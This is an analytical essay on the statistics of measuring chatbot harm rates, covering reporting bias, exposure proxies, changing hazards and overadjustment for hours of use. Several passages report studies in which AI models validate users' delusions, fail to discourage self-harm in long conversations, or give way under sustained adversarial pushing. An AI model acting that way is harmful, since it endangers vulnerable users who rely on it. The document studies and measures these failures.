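Slow harms are the hardest to count because they may never produce anything to report. Among the 1,331 child-related incidents, Jiao and colleagues classed 316 as sexualisation and 131 as sexual exploitation, but only 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They had a category for desensitisation and found no cases. They caution that these counts don't mean sexualisation is a bigger problem than dependency, since dependency builds up in private and rarely leads to a distinct event.

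One of their examples is a 14-year-old who formed a close relationship with a Character.AI persona over several months and then died by suicide. They classed the harm as loss of life. Many other teenagers may have become just as dependent without dying, and most of them would never appear in the data. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but the scale on its *Harm Taxonomy* page also misses diffuse harms that build up across many events.

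This bias affects comparisons between products. If a companion app mostly causes slow emotional harm while an image generator causes sudden public scandals, the image generator will have more reports for the same amount of suffering. The companion app would then look safer by comparison, although many people would expect the opposite bias, given the attention such apps get.

In some cases, the person harmed never used the product. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to create fake nude images of female classmates, who spent no time on the app themselves. Dividing the number of victims by the boys' hours of use gives a legitimate rate, but it doesn't describe the risk to a user. Using the girls' hours instead would give an absurdly high rate or an undefined one. Such cases are not a minor exception, since sexualisation and sexual exploitation together make up a third of the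 incidents Jiao and colleagues collected.

### Three times the rate with equal harm

Suppose a companion app and a homework tool each cause 100 harms per million hours of use. If people report 30% of the app's harms and 10% of the tool's, the app will have 30 reports per million hours and the tool will have 10. The app's report rate is three times the tool's, although both products cause harm at the same rate.

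Neither more precise data on hours nor separating hours of distress from other hours would help, because the error comes from differences in how likely harm is to be reported. If reporting is three times as likely for the app in both strata, each will show a threefold difference, and so will any standardised comparison.

In the Poisson regression, the error goes straight into the coefficient for the product:

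estimated b = log(true rate ratio) + log(ratio of reporting probabilities)

Here that is 0 + log(3), or about 1.1. Every report about the app is subject to the app's reporting probability, so the data cannot be used to separate the two terms. A thousand times as many reports would only give a more precise estimate of their sum.

An analyst could allow for the uncertainty by assuming that each product's reporting probability is between 5% and 50%. If the app's report rate is three times the tool's, its true harm rate could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 30 times the tool's. The harm reports can't narrow this range, though a sampled audit of conversations could.

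### GitHub stars and other stand-ins

Reporting bias affects the numerator of a harm rate, the number of harms. The denominator, hours of use, is often no more reliable, because companies rarely publish it and analysts use whatever substitute data they can find.

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Starring a project is much like bookmarking it. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They used this index as the offset in a regression on 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The model also included a curved time trend and worldwide Google searches for "deepfake".

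A star shows that someone was interested in a program, but they may never have run it. A person who stars a project and never opens it counts as much as one who uses it to make a thousand fake images, and people who use a commercial app instead aren't counted. If stars grow tenfold while use and harm both double, harm per star will fall by 80% even though harm per use is unchanged.

Another problem is that the researchers scaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so its highest value is exactly ten times its lowest. Multiplying an index by a constant doesn't affect a regression like this one, but fitting it to a fixed range does. Even if the weighted stars had grown 500-fold, exposure would enter the model as having grown tenfold.

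They then calculated a "risk" signal for each month by comparing the actual number of incidents with the number the model predicted. This signal moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, which they describe as an irreversible shift. But the predicted number already includes the time trend, so the signal measures departures from the model's curve rather than the level of risk. It would have stayed flat if incidents per unit of exposure had risen smoothly along that curve.

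The results for 2025 depend heavily on the denominator. In a more detailed version of the analysis, February to September 2025 had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. But the signal was close to its long-run average, partly because the star index had grown so much, and the six-phase rules labelled the period "Rare Mitigated". In the main analysis, the same months fall within a period labelled "Endemic Unmitigated". The researchers leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the denominator just grew faster than the number of incidents.

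The researchers tested half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, and the main break still fell between September 2021 and February 2022. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on how quickly old stars lose weight, but it can't show that stars measure use. The researchers acknowledge that the phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

Web traffic is closer to real use, and Mengesha and colleagues relied on it to estimate the size of the whole chatbot market. But it counts visits to websites and misses time spent in phone apps. Suppose that a general assistant and a companion app each have 10 million hours of use and 100 reports. If people spend 80% of the assistant's hours in a browser but only 20% of the companion app's, an analyst who counts only browser hours gets this:

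| | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 100 |
| All hours | 10 million | 10 million |
| Browser hours | 8 million | 2 million |
| Reports per million hours | 10 | 10 |
| Reports per million browser hours | 12.5 | 50 |

The companion app looks four times as dangerous because more of its hours are missing.

Company figures on users have a similar problem. OpenAI publishes weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google publishes monthly users for its Gemini app. A product with 100 million monthly users might have half who open it every week and half who open it only once in a four-week month. It would then average 62.5 million weekly users, made up of 50 million regular users and 12.5 million occasional ones. Treating its monthly figure as weekly would overstate its use by 60% and make its harm rate look too low. Even when two products both publish weekly figures, those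 figures don't measure how long people spend using them.

### How big the bias would have to be

The best reply to the sceptics is that a bias has to be large to explain a large difference. The three sources of error combine like this, if both products have the same mix of use:

ratio of measured rates = true rate ratio × ratio of reporting probabilities × error in relative exposure

If the hours are accurate and the app has six times as many harm reports per hour as the homework tool, differences in reporting alone can explain the gap only if the app's harms are six times as likely to lead to a report. That is impossible if at least 20% of the homework tool's harms lead to reports, because even a 100% reporting probability for the app would be at most five times as high.

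This argument works well for Waymo. Its injury crash rate was 82% lower than the human benchmark. Underreporting could explain the whole gap only if the company left out more than four-fifths of the injury crashes it is legally required to report, which seems very unlikely.

For chatbots, the argument is much weaker because reporting probabilities may be tiny. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 database entries, compared with an estimated 4 million bad responses, though most of those responses were much less serious than the recorded cases. If 1% of one product's serious harms led to a report, a reporting probability of only 6% for the other product would produce a sixfold difference, and one well-known lawsuit might be enough to raise the probability that much.

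Several modest errors can multiply into a large one. If harms from the companion app are twice as likely to be reported, a third of its hours are missing from the data, and its users are at twice the risk to begin with, its measured harm rate will be 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 times that of the comparison product, even if the two are equally safe. Biases that are each too small to explain a measured difference can therefore explain it together.

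Harm reports may show trends over time even when they can't support comparisons between products, because a steady bias cancels out. Deepfake incidents, for example, rose from 0.7 a month between October 2021 and December 2022 to 6.7 a month over the next two years. Reporting alone could explain this only if deepfake harms had become nearly ten times as likely to enter the database. Abraham and colleagues estimate that a jump in Google searches from their average to their peak would raise incidents about fivefold. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger effect (p = 0.121), but it makes a real increase in the number of deepfake harms plausible. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people made, so we can't tell whether harm per use also rose.

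A company's own records could avoid many of these problems, because the company can count complaints and hours for the same users over the same period. McGregor tells companies that incident reporting is the most effective way to show that their technology is getting safer. A company could still miss harms that users never mention, and it could compare its rate with a competitor's only if both recorded complaints in the same way.

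### Expert judgement instead of a formula

Abraham and colleagues accept that their models can't recover the pattern of collisions from incident reports. They propose that experts interpret the reports instead, much as health agencies declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic while case counts were incomplete. A panel that knows the industry could recognise that a Tesla crash is a different kind of event from a robotaxi crash, or notice that a company has just launched in a new city.

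This is a sensible use of the reports, but the paper offers little evidence that it works. The researchers reasoned through the database entries themselves instead of convening an independent panel, setting aside the Tesla incidents and concentrating on California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 and the Cruise dragging in October 2023. In their view, this recovered two of the most important changes in the collision record.

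The dates don't fit the shifts in the collision record very well. February 2016 is almost three years before the comparison starts. The record shifts in August 2023, two months before the dragging, and the shift closest to June 2022 came six months earlier. The record has five shifts in a little over six years, so about three-quarters of all months are within six months of one, and dates picked at random would often fit as well. The same team had also analysed the collision record, so it wasn't judging blind, just as investigators aren't when they know which nurse was on duty.

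The reasoning also depends on the researchers' argument that companies seeking profit avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. That may be a fair guess for robotaxis, but it assumes that risk per mile stays roughly constant, which a harm rate is meant to test. It would be a poor guess for companion apps, where a design that keeps lonely people talking could increase both profit and harm. The researchers acknowledge that their method detects changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Yet they conclude that someone reasoning this way can make "grounded declarations of incident risk", which goes further than their example supports.

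Such declarations can also spread widely. Early in 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later the Guardian ran a story with "study finds" in its headline. The database draws on news coverage, and that coverage now included its own editors' judgement. Researchers could test whether expert judgement adds anything by giving outside experts only the database entries, asking them to date the main changes in risk, and comparing their answers with collision records the experts had never seen.

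## Does harm rise in step with hours of use?

A rate per hour counts ten hours of use by one person the same as one hour each by ten people. If the rate is constant, doubling the hours doubles the expected number of reports.

Whether harm rises in step with hours of use depends on where the extra hours come from. If a companion app doubles its hours by attracting twice as many users with the same habits, harm should roughly double. But if the same people each spend twice as long on it, harm could rise to much less or much more than double.

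Suppose that reports grow as a power of hours:

reports = constant × hours^k, so reports per hour = constant × hours^(k − 1)

The offset assumes that k is 1. If k is 0.7, a context with ten times the hours of another gets about five times as many reports (10^0.7). Its rate per hour is then about half the other's, so it looks twice as safe only because it gets more use. If k is 1.3, its rate is about double the other's.

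Driving shows a pattern like the first one. People who drive few miles a year tend to have more crashes per mile than people who drive a lot, partly because they do more of their driving on town streets and less on freeways, and they may also be out of practice. Older drivers tend to drive little, and their crash rate per mile looks much worse when compared with all drivers than with younger people who have a similar annual mileage. Chatbots could easily work the same way. Someone who uses a general assistant only in a crisis adds few hours but a lot of risk, while a daily user may add hundreds of hours spent on recipes and emails. Public data on chatbots are too sparse to estimate k.

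### A ratio that depends on when the counting stops

Kraemer (2009), in *Events per person-time (incidence rate)*, argued that a ratio of incidence rates is unquestionably valid only when the hazards are constant, which she thought was seldom true in medicine. Otherwise, in her view, the ratio is ambiguous at best, even in an ideal study where everyone starts at the same time and nobody drops out.

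In an invented example, App A causes six harms per million users in the first month after they sign up and none after that. App B causes one harm per million users every month.

| Months of follow-up | App A, harms per million user-months | App B, harms per million user-months | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the apps are the same throughout. App A is worse for someone who will lose interest after a month but better for someone who will stay for a year. If risk is highest when people start using an app, a newly launched app will also look worse than an identical one launched years ago, because most of its users are new.

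Drug trial researchers face the same difficulty with side effects. Allignol, Beyersmann and Schmoor (2016), in *Statistical issues in the analysis of adverse events in time-to-event data*, explain that events per person-time is a valid estimate of the hazard if the hazard is constant. If the same event can happen to a person more than once, the hazard must also not depend on how often it has already happened. For a companion app, that would mean that a user who has harmed themselves once is no more likely than any other user to do so in the future, which is hard to believe.

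One alternative they describe, the *Nelson–Aalen estimator*, doesn't assume a constant hazard. Each time someone comes to harm, the analyst divides the number harmed at that moment by the number of people still under observation, and adds the result to a running total. Plotted over time, the total is a straight line if the hazard is constant and bends if it isn't. In their example, a cancer trial with 200 patients, the lines seemed to bend. An estimate that assumed constant hazards still came close to the right overall probability of a side effect by the end of follow-up, though such an estimate can get the timing wrong.

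Some patients in that trial died before they could have the side effect. Statisticians call this a *competing event*, and the equivalent for a chatbot might be a user deleting the app before coming to any harm. The SAVVY project, a collaboration of drug companies and universities, tested how much such problems affect results in 17 trials covering 186 types of side effect. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* that ignoring competing events caused more error than wrongly assuming a constant hazard. They recommend the *Aalen–Johansen estimator*, which weights each new harm by the chance of reaching that point with neither a harm nor a competing event.

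That is reassuring about constant hazards, but mainly for estimating the probability that a patient is ever harmed. Comparisons of AI products usually use a ratio of rates, and the project found a larger problem with that measure. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues (2020) compared the ratio of rates with the hazard ratio from *Cox regression*, which allows the hazard to change over time as long as the ratio between the two groups stays the same. The ratio of rates averaged 0.80 times the Cox ratio. On average, a treatment that raised the hazard by 50% would therefore appear to raise it by only 20%.

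In these randomised trials, the two groups had similar follow-up, with medians of 927 and 896 days. Two AI products can differ far more in how long people use them, so the error could be larger. Cox regression would not correct the comparison of apps A and B either, because their hazard ratio changes from 6 to 0 after the first month.

### The third hour of a conversation

With chatbots, the hazard could also change within a single sitting. Suppose it is one harm per million hours during the first hour of a session and five per million hours afterwards. An app that people use for half an hour at a time has a rate of 1 per million hours. An app with three-hour sessions has:

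(1 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.7 harms per million hours

The second app's harm rate is 3.7 times as high, even though the two apps are equally safe at the same minute of a session. Whether the product causes the long sessions is a separate question.

*Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) gives a reason to expect this pattern. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

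Two months later OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, picked because they were likely to go wrong. It said the new model's safety held up "better" over long conversations, so some decline probably remained. In 2026 OpenAI tested short safety summaries that carry relevant context between conversations on ChatGPT's then-default model. The summaries improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

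Outside researchers have found that the effect of conversation length varies a lot between models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models 589 excerpts from these conversations and had another model judge the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added.

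This increase is real but much smaller than in the example above. If the hazard rose only 1.4-fold after the first hour, three-hour sessions would have a rate about 25% higher than half-hour ones, instead of 3.7 times as high. Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because only conversations with enough earlier messages counted towards the longer condition in these tests, while the baseline stayed the same. But a bad reply may do more damage late in a conversation, when the user has come to trust the chatbot, and the study did not measure damage.

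Moore and colleagues found that an extra 100 messages in a conversation raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of romantic or similarly personal ones by about 6, after allowing for how the chatbot had already behaved in that conversation. They found no clear effect on flattery or on replies that actively helped with harm. Newer models were not consistently better.

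Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, found that a longer conversation history can make some models riskier and others safer. A researcher played a vulnerable man who gradually became convinced that the world was a simulation. The team then tested five models with none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns as history, and human raters scored each model's next reply for risk on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer, challenging the delusion and suggesting outside help more as the history grew.

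Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the first message, with a score of 1.65. In a test without any history, GPT-4o would score less than half as high as Grok. With the full history, GPT-4o scored 2.12, above Grok's overall average of 1.91. Each score is based on about a dozen prompts with one reply to each, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. If two products' hazards change differently as conversations get longer, the ratio of their harm rates depends on how long people talk, and no single ratio describes them.

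Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the situation as a mental health problem between days 3 and 6, and two GPT-5.1 models did so on days 7 and 14. Six others took until day 21 or later, and four never did. The messages became more alarming each day, so the study can't separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a sicker user. But if a model starts treating the situation as a mental health problem only after three weeks, the later hours may well be safer than the earlier ones.

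The change may also come much sooner than an hour into a session. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three smaller open-weight models talk to copies of themselves that kept pushing a harmful request. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the 51st. About 70% of the fall happened within six replies, which might take a real user ten minutes. However, typical users don't persistently try to get round a refusal, and a lonely person talking late into the night may never do so.

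*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT generations and found that every model was worst at detecting crises in the "deepening" phase of a conversation. Estimating a separate hazard rate for each phase would capture this pattern better than assuming a rate that rises steadily with time.

Usage logs can show a rising hazard even when nobody's risk rises, which is why experiments like those with replayed conversations are valuable. Suppose 99% of sessions are ordinary and last an hour, at a hazard of 1 per million hours, while the other 1% involve people in distress who stay for three hours at a constant hazard of 5 per million hours. The average hazard is 1.04 in the first hour and 5 in the second and third, when only the people in distress are still there. A log would show almost the same pattern as in the earlier example, although no conversation became more dangerous as it went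 on. Moore and colleagues and Nicholls and colleagues kept the user's latest message the same and changed only what came before it, so distressed people staying longer can't explain their results.

### Hours, sessions, messages or users

Air travel shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The risk of a fatal accident is concentrated around take-off and landing, and the hours of cruising in between add comparatively little. If all the risk came from take-off and landing, a 5,000-mile flight would be as safe as a 500-mile flight, but its risk per mile would be a tenth as high. Any growth in the average length of flights would therefore account for part of the long-term fall in deaths per passenger mile, even though longer flights don't make take-off or landing safer.

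The example with the two session lengths has the opposite problem, because the risk builds up later. Here are the figures if each app gets 60 million hours of use:

| | Half-hour sessions | Three-hour sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 120 million | 20 million | |
| Expected harms | 60 | 220 | 3.7 |
| Harms per million hours | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Harms per million sessions | 0.5 | 11 | 22 |
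| Harms per million hours, first hour of a session only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching from hours to sessions makes the comparison much worse, because a three-hour session contains six times as much use as a half-hour one and also includes the riskier later hours. Only the last row shows that the apps are equally safe at the same point in a session.

Messages are a better unit than hours if harm mostly comes from single bad answers, such as a wrong dose of a medicine. If people send 60 messages an hour on one app and 20 on another, and every message carries the same risk, the first app will look three times as dangerous per hour. Messages work poorly as a unit for harm that builds up, because a person's 500th message of the night counts the same as the first.

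OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show that rates can differ depending on whether users or messages are counted, even within one product. About 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These signs appeared in 0.03% and 0.01% of messages, respectively. Attachment was about twice as common as psychosis or mania among users and about three times as common among messages, though rounding makes the second comparison rough. If users who showed attachment sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages showed it. Their other messages would still count as exposure in a rate per message.

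Rates per user and per hour are linked by a simple identity:

harms per user = harms per hour × hours per user

Allignol and colleagues mention the same relationship for trials, where the share of patients with a side effect equals the rate multiplied by the average follow-up time. A companion app could cause as much harm per hour as a homework tool and still cause 20 times as much harm per user, if people spend 20 times as long on it. A parent deciding whether to allow the app probably cares most about the risk per user over a year. An engineer checking whether a new version gives worse answers would do better with a rate per message or per hour, split by how long the conversation has lasted.

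No unit is right for every purpose, but an analyst can look for the one in which the hazard is most nearly constant. For airliners, the hazard is more nearly constant per flight than per mile. For chatbots, the best unit probably differs by type of harm, so it is sensible to choose one before seeing the results and to report at least one other. Readers need both results because a deployment could have three times another's harm rate per hour but half its rate per user.

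### Estimating the exponent instead of assuming it

The regression can also test whether harm is proportional to hours. Instead of fixing the coefficient on log(hours) at one, the analyst estimates it:

log(expected reports) = k × log(hours) + a + b × context

If k is near 1, the offset did not distort the comparison. If k is near 0.7, heavily used products have lower harm rates per hour than they would if harm rose in proportion to hours, and exp(b) now compares contexts at equal hours.

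This needs several products of each kind. Suppose there is only one companion app and one assistant, and the app has ten times the hours and five times the reports. The data would fit a k of 1 if the app is half as risky as the assistant, but they would also fit a k of 0.7 if the products are equally risky, and two data points aren't enough to tell which is right.

It also helps to separate the number of people from the time each of them spends:

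log(expected reports) = log(users) + k × log(hours per user) + a + b × context

The exponent on the number of users is fixed at one, because twice as many similar people should experience about twice as much harm. Only the exponent on time per person is estimated. Records of individual users would be much better for estimating it than monthly totals for one growing product, because most of the growth in those totals may come from new users.

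Even with good records, a small number of reports gives only a rough estimate of k. With 20 reports in total across products whose hours typically differ from the average by a factor of about three, the 95% interval for k in the first model extends roughly 0.4 either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.7 would be consistent with 1. The interval would be wider if reports are clustered.

Errors in the hours pull the estimate of k towards zero. Suppose that harm really is proportional to hours, and that the true hours again differ from the average by a factor of about three. If an analyst estimates them from web traffic and is typically off by a factor of about two, the fitted k will be around 0.7, not 1. This happens because the products that seem to have the most hours are partly those whose hours the analyst overestimated, and they have fewer reports than their estimated hours would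 predict. An exponent below one may therefore be due more to errors in the traffic data than to anything about heavy users, so estimating k instead of fixing it at 1 is worth doing with company logs but risky with proxies such as web traffic.

To model time in session, the analyst splits each product's hours into first hours and later ones, much as the earlier model separated hours of distress from other hours:

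log(expected reports) = log(hours) + a + b × app + c × later

*Later* is 1 for use after the first hour of a session and 0 before. In the example with the two session lengths, exp(c) is 5 and exp(b) is 1, so the false difference between the apps disappears. The hazard must still be constant within each part, but this assumption is more plausible for shorter intervals. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 responded very differently to a long history, so the model should also include an app × later term to let the effect of time differ between products.

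It is hard to know when the harm occurred. From a news story about a teenager who talked to a chatbot for months, an analyst can't tell whether the harm occurred in the first hour of a session or the third. Someone may also come to harm the next morning, after closing the app for the night. The analyst would need the chat logs and would have to decide in advance how far back to look, as with the suspected poisonings on the hospital ward.

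### Pearson's warning about shared denominators

Dividing by hours can also create a correlation between two unrelated quantities. The statistician Karl Pearson described the problem in 1897, when biologists often compared ratios of body measurements. If three unrelated quantities x, y and z vary by about the same percentage, the ratios x/z and y/z will have a correlation of about 0.5, because a small z makes both ratios larger.

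Suppose an analyst checks whether harm reports reflect real trouble by comparing harm reports per hour with one-star reviews per hour across 50 companion apps. The two rates are correlated, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both are divided by the same estimate of hours. The estimates come from web traffic, and for an app used mostly on phones the estimate may be half the true figure, which doubles both rates. On a logarithmic scale, if these errors vary as much across apps as the true rates do, the two estimated rates will have a correlation of 0.5 even when true harm and true dissatisfaction are unrelated.

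Plotting a harm rate against hours of use can also mislead. If newspapers published two stories about every app, whatever its size, an app with 1 million hours of use would have 2 reports per million hours, and one with 100 million hours would have 0.02. The smaller app would look a hundred times as dangerous. Across many apps, the plot would show risk falling smoothly as use rises, but only because the same two reports are divided by more hours.

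Despite Pearson's warning, a correlation between two hourly rates can be genuine if the hours are accurate and the analyst wants to know about harm per hour. The risk of a false correlation is greatest when analysts divide several figures by the same rough estimate, such as an estimate of traffic. In the example of the 50 apps, dividing the reviews by a separately measured number of users would remove the shared error, and plotting the raw counts against hours would show whether reports rise with use.

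## Should hours be adjusted away if the product causes them?

A chatbot's design can change how long people talk to it, but dividing harm reports by hours treats the hours as fixed. If long use harms people and the design prolongs use, the adjusted rate leaves out some of the harm that the product causes.

Suppose a companion app adds a feature that lets its characters send the first message of the evening, and half of the app's two million users turn it on. The hazard is 2 harms per million hours with or without the feature, and every harm leads to a report.

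| | Feature off | Feature on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 million | 1 |
| Hours per user per week | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours per year | 52 million | 104 million | 2 |
| Harm reports per year | 104 | 208 | 2 |
| Reports per million hours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reports per million users | 104 | 208 | 2 |

The table fits two explanations. Lonely people, who were already talking to the app for two hours a week, may have been more likely to switch the feature on. Loneliness would then be a confounder, and removing the feature would prevent no harm. Alternatively, the users may have been alike to begin with, and the feature may have increased their use from one hour a week to two. The extra hours would then be a mediator, and removing the feature would prevent 104 harms a year. Ten more years of the same figures would not help determine which explanation is correct.

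The rate ratio per hour correctly shows no effect if lonely people chose the feature. But if the feature lengthened use, the ratio per user correctly shows that it doubles harm, which dividing by hours hides. Dividing by hours caused the opposite error in the earlier comparison of a companion app with a general assistant, where it made an equally safe app look 6.2 times as dangerous.

Harms per user equal harms per hour times hours per user, so the ratio per user is the ratio per hour times the ratio of hours per user, here 1 × 2 = 2. Suppose the company also improves its safety filters, so that an hour with the feature carries 30% less risk than an hour without it. The ratio per hour falls to 0.7, but the ratio per user is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The company could truthfully report 30% fewer harms per hour even if the feature had caused its users to suffer 40% more harm.

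In the Poisson regression, the choice comes down to the offset:

log(expected reports) = log(users) + a + b × feature

With log(users) as the offset, exp(b) is 2 in the original example. With log(hours), it is 1.

### Overadjustment

Epidemiologists call it *overadjustment bias* when adjusting for a variable makes an estimate worse. A common cause is adjusting for a mediator when the goal is to estimate the total effect. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the whole effect passes through one mediator, adjusting for it makes the estimated effect exactly zero. The evening messages do harm only by adding hours, so adjusting for hours makes their estimated effect zero.

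Overadjustment can make an effect look too large, although many researchers assume it can only make one look too small. Smit and colleagues show this with simulated data in which education raises the risk of breast cancer by some routes but lowers it by making women less likely to smoke. The two nearly cancel out, so the more educated women have a risk only 2 percentage points higher. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective route and raises the estimate to 13 points. If the route through the mediator is the stronger of two opposing routes, adjusting for it can reverse the direction of the estimated effect. This happens with the evening messages with better filters, which raise harm per user by 40% but seem to lower harm by 30% after division by hours.

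A ratio per hour can be a valid estimate of the product's *direct effect* on harm, meaning the part that doesn't work through longer use. But this also assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both hours and harm. Distress is an obvious candidate, and it can bias the estimate even in a randomised experiment.

Suppose the company gives the feature to a million users at random and withholds it from another million. In each group, 100,000 people are in distress, and 1 in 1,000 of them come to harm each year, compared with 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. Neither the feature nor the hours of use affect anyone's risk. The feature raises the number of heavy users from 50,000 to 80,000 among people in distress, and from 50,000 to 320,000 among everyone else.

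| | Users | Harms | Harms per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, feature off | 100,000 | 55 | 55 |
| Heavy users, feature on | 400,000 | 112 | 28 |
| Light users, feature off | 900,000 | 135 | 15 |
| Light users, feature on | 600,000 | 78 | 13 |
| All users, feature off | 1 million | 190 | 19 |
| All users, feature on | 1 million | 190 | 19 |

The feature has no effect on distress, but it appears to lower the risk slightly for light users and by more than half for heavy users. Half of the heavy users without the feature are in distress, compared with only a fifth of those with it, because the feature leads many people who are not in distress to become heavy users. Comparing people with similar hours therefore undoes the randomisation. Statisticians call hours a *collider* in this case because both the feature and distress affect them.

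The bias can also go the other way. If the heaviest users without the feature were mostly contented people with a lot of free time, the feature would look harmful among heavy users. Adjusting for distress as well as hours would solve the problem in the table only if the company could measure distress accurately.

One regression usually can't estimate both the effect of hours and the total effect of the product. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, explains that if variable A confounds the effect of variable B, then B mediates the effect of A. If a product affects both hours and harm, a model has to include the product to estimate the effect of hours, but it has to leave hours out to estimate the total effect of the product.

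### Which rate answers which question

The rate per hour describes the risk of an hour of use, so an engineer can use it to check a new version's answers if the mix of users and conversations stays the same. The rate per user is better for estimating the effect of offering a product or feature, because it includes any harm from longer use.

"Users" should mean everyone who was offered the product, not just those who are still active. Suppose a million people sign up for each of two apps. After a year, 400,000 still use the first and 800,000 still use the second, because its design makes it hard to leave. If harm per active user is the same, the second app causes twice as much harm that year. Dividing by active users hides this difference, as dividing by hours did.

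Total harm measures the burden on the public. Suppose the evening messages do double people's hours, all two million users have them, and the messages also attract 500,000 new users with the same habits. The app will then have 520 harm reports a year, compared with 208 if nobody had the feature. The total is 2.5 times as high, although the rate per user only doubles and the rate per hour stays the same. To estimate the extra burden on society, an analyst would also have to subtract the harm that the new users would have suffered without the app.

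### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial of chatbot use and wellbeing shows the difference between randomised and chosen hours. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. According to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

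The design of the chatbot affected how long people used it. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The engaging voice therefore increased use by about 42% over text, but by only 11% over the neutral voice. Participants who could choose any topic averaged 6.02 minutes, about a minute more than the others. Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most.

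These differences are good evidence that design can lengthen use, although the loss of over 60% of recruits weakens the randomisation.

The trial is much weaker evidence on whether longer use does harm, because participants chose their own minutes above the minimum. Those who spent more time were lonelier after four weeks (regression coefficient for daily time 0.03), socialised less with other people (−0.05), and scored higher for emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, so the link isn't just due to people who were already lonely using ChatGPT more. But a break-up in the second week might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

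The main comparison of voice with text adjusts for daily time, which is a mediator. At equal daily time, both voices were linked to slightly less loneliness than text, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. But people assigned to a voice spent more time, and more time was associated with more loneliness. If the extra minutes did some harm, the adjusted comparison excludes that harm and makes the voices look better than they are.

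Adjusting for minutes may also compare different kinds of people. Six minutes a day was well above average in the text group but about average in the engaging voice group. If distress drives heavy use, a text user at six minutes was more likely to be distressed than a voice user at six minutes. Simply comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for minutes, would avoid both problems.

The results for dependence and problematic use have a similar problem. The researchers adjusted for "initial" values of both, but measured them after participants had used the chatbot for a week. The adjustment therefore removes part of any effect the assigned version had during that week.

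On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised less. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, because every group in the trial used a chatbot.

### Holding time fixed, and taking the chatbot away

Later trials had better comparisons. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, for example, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship. They changed the internal activity of an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it warmer or colder by set amounts. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

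The warmer versions raised participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale compared with the colder versions, and raised their intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points. But they had no clear effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

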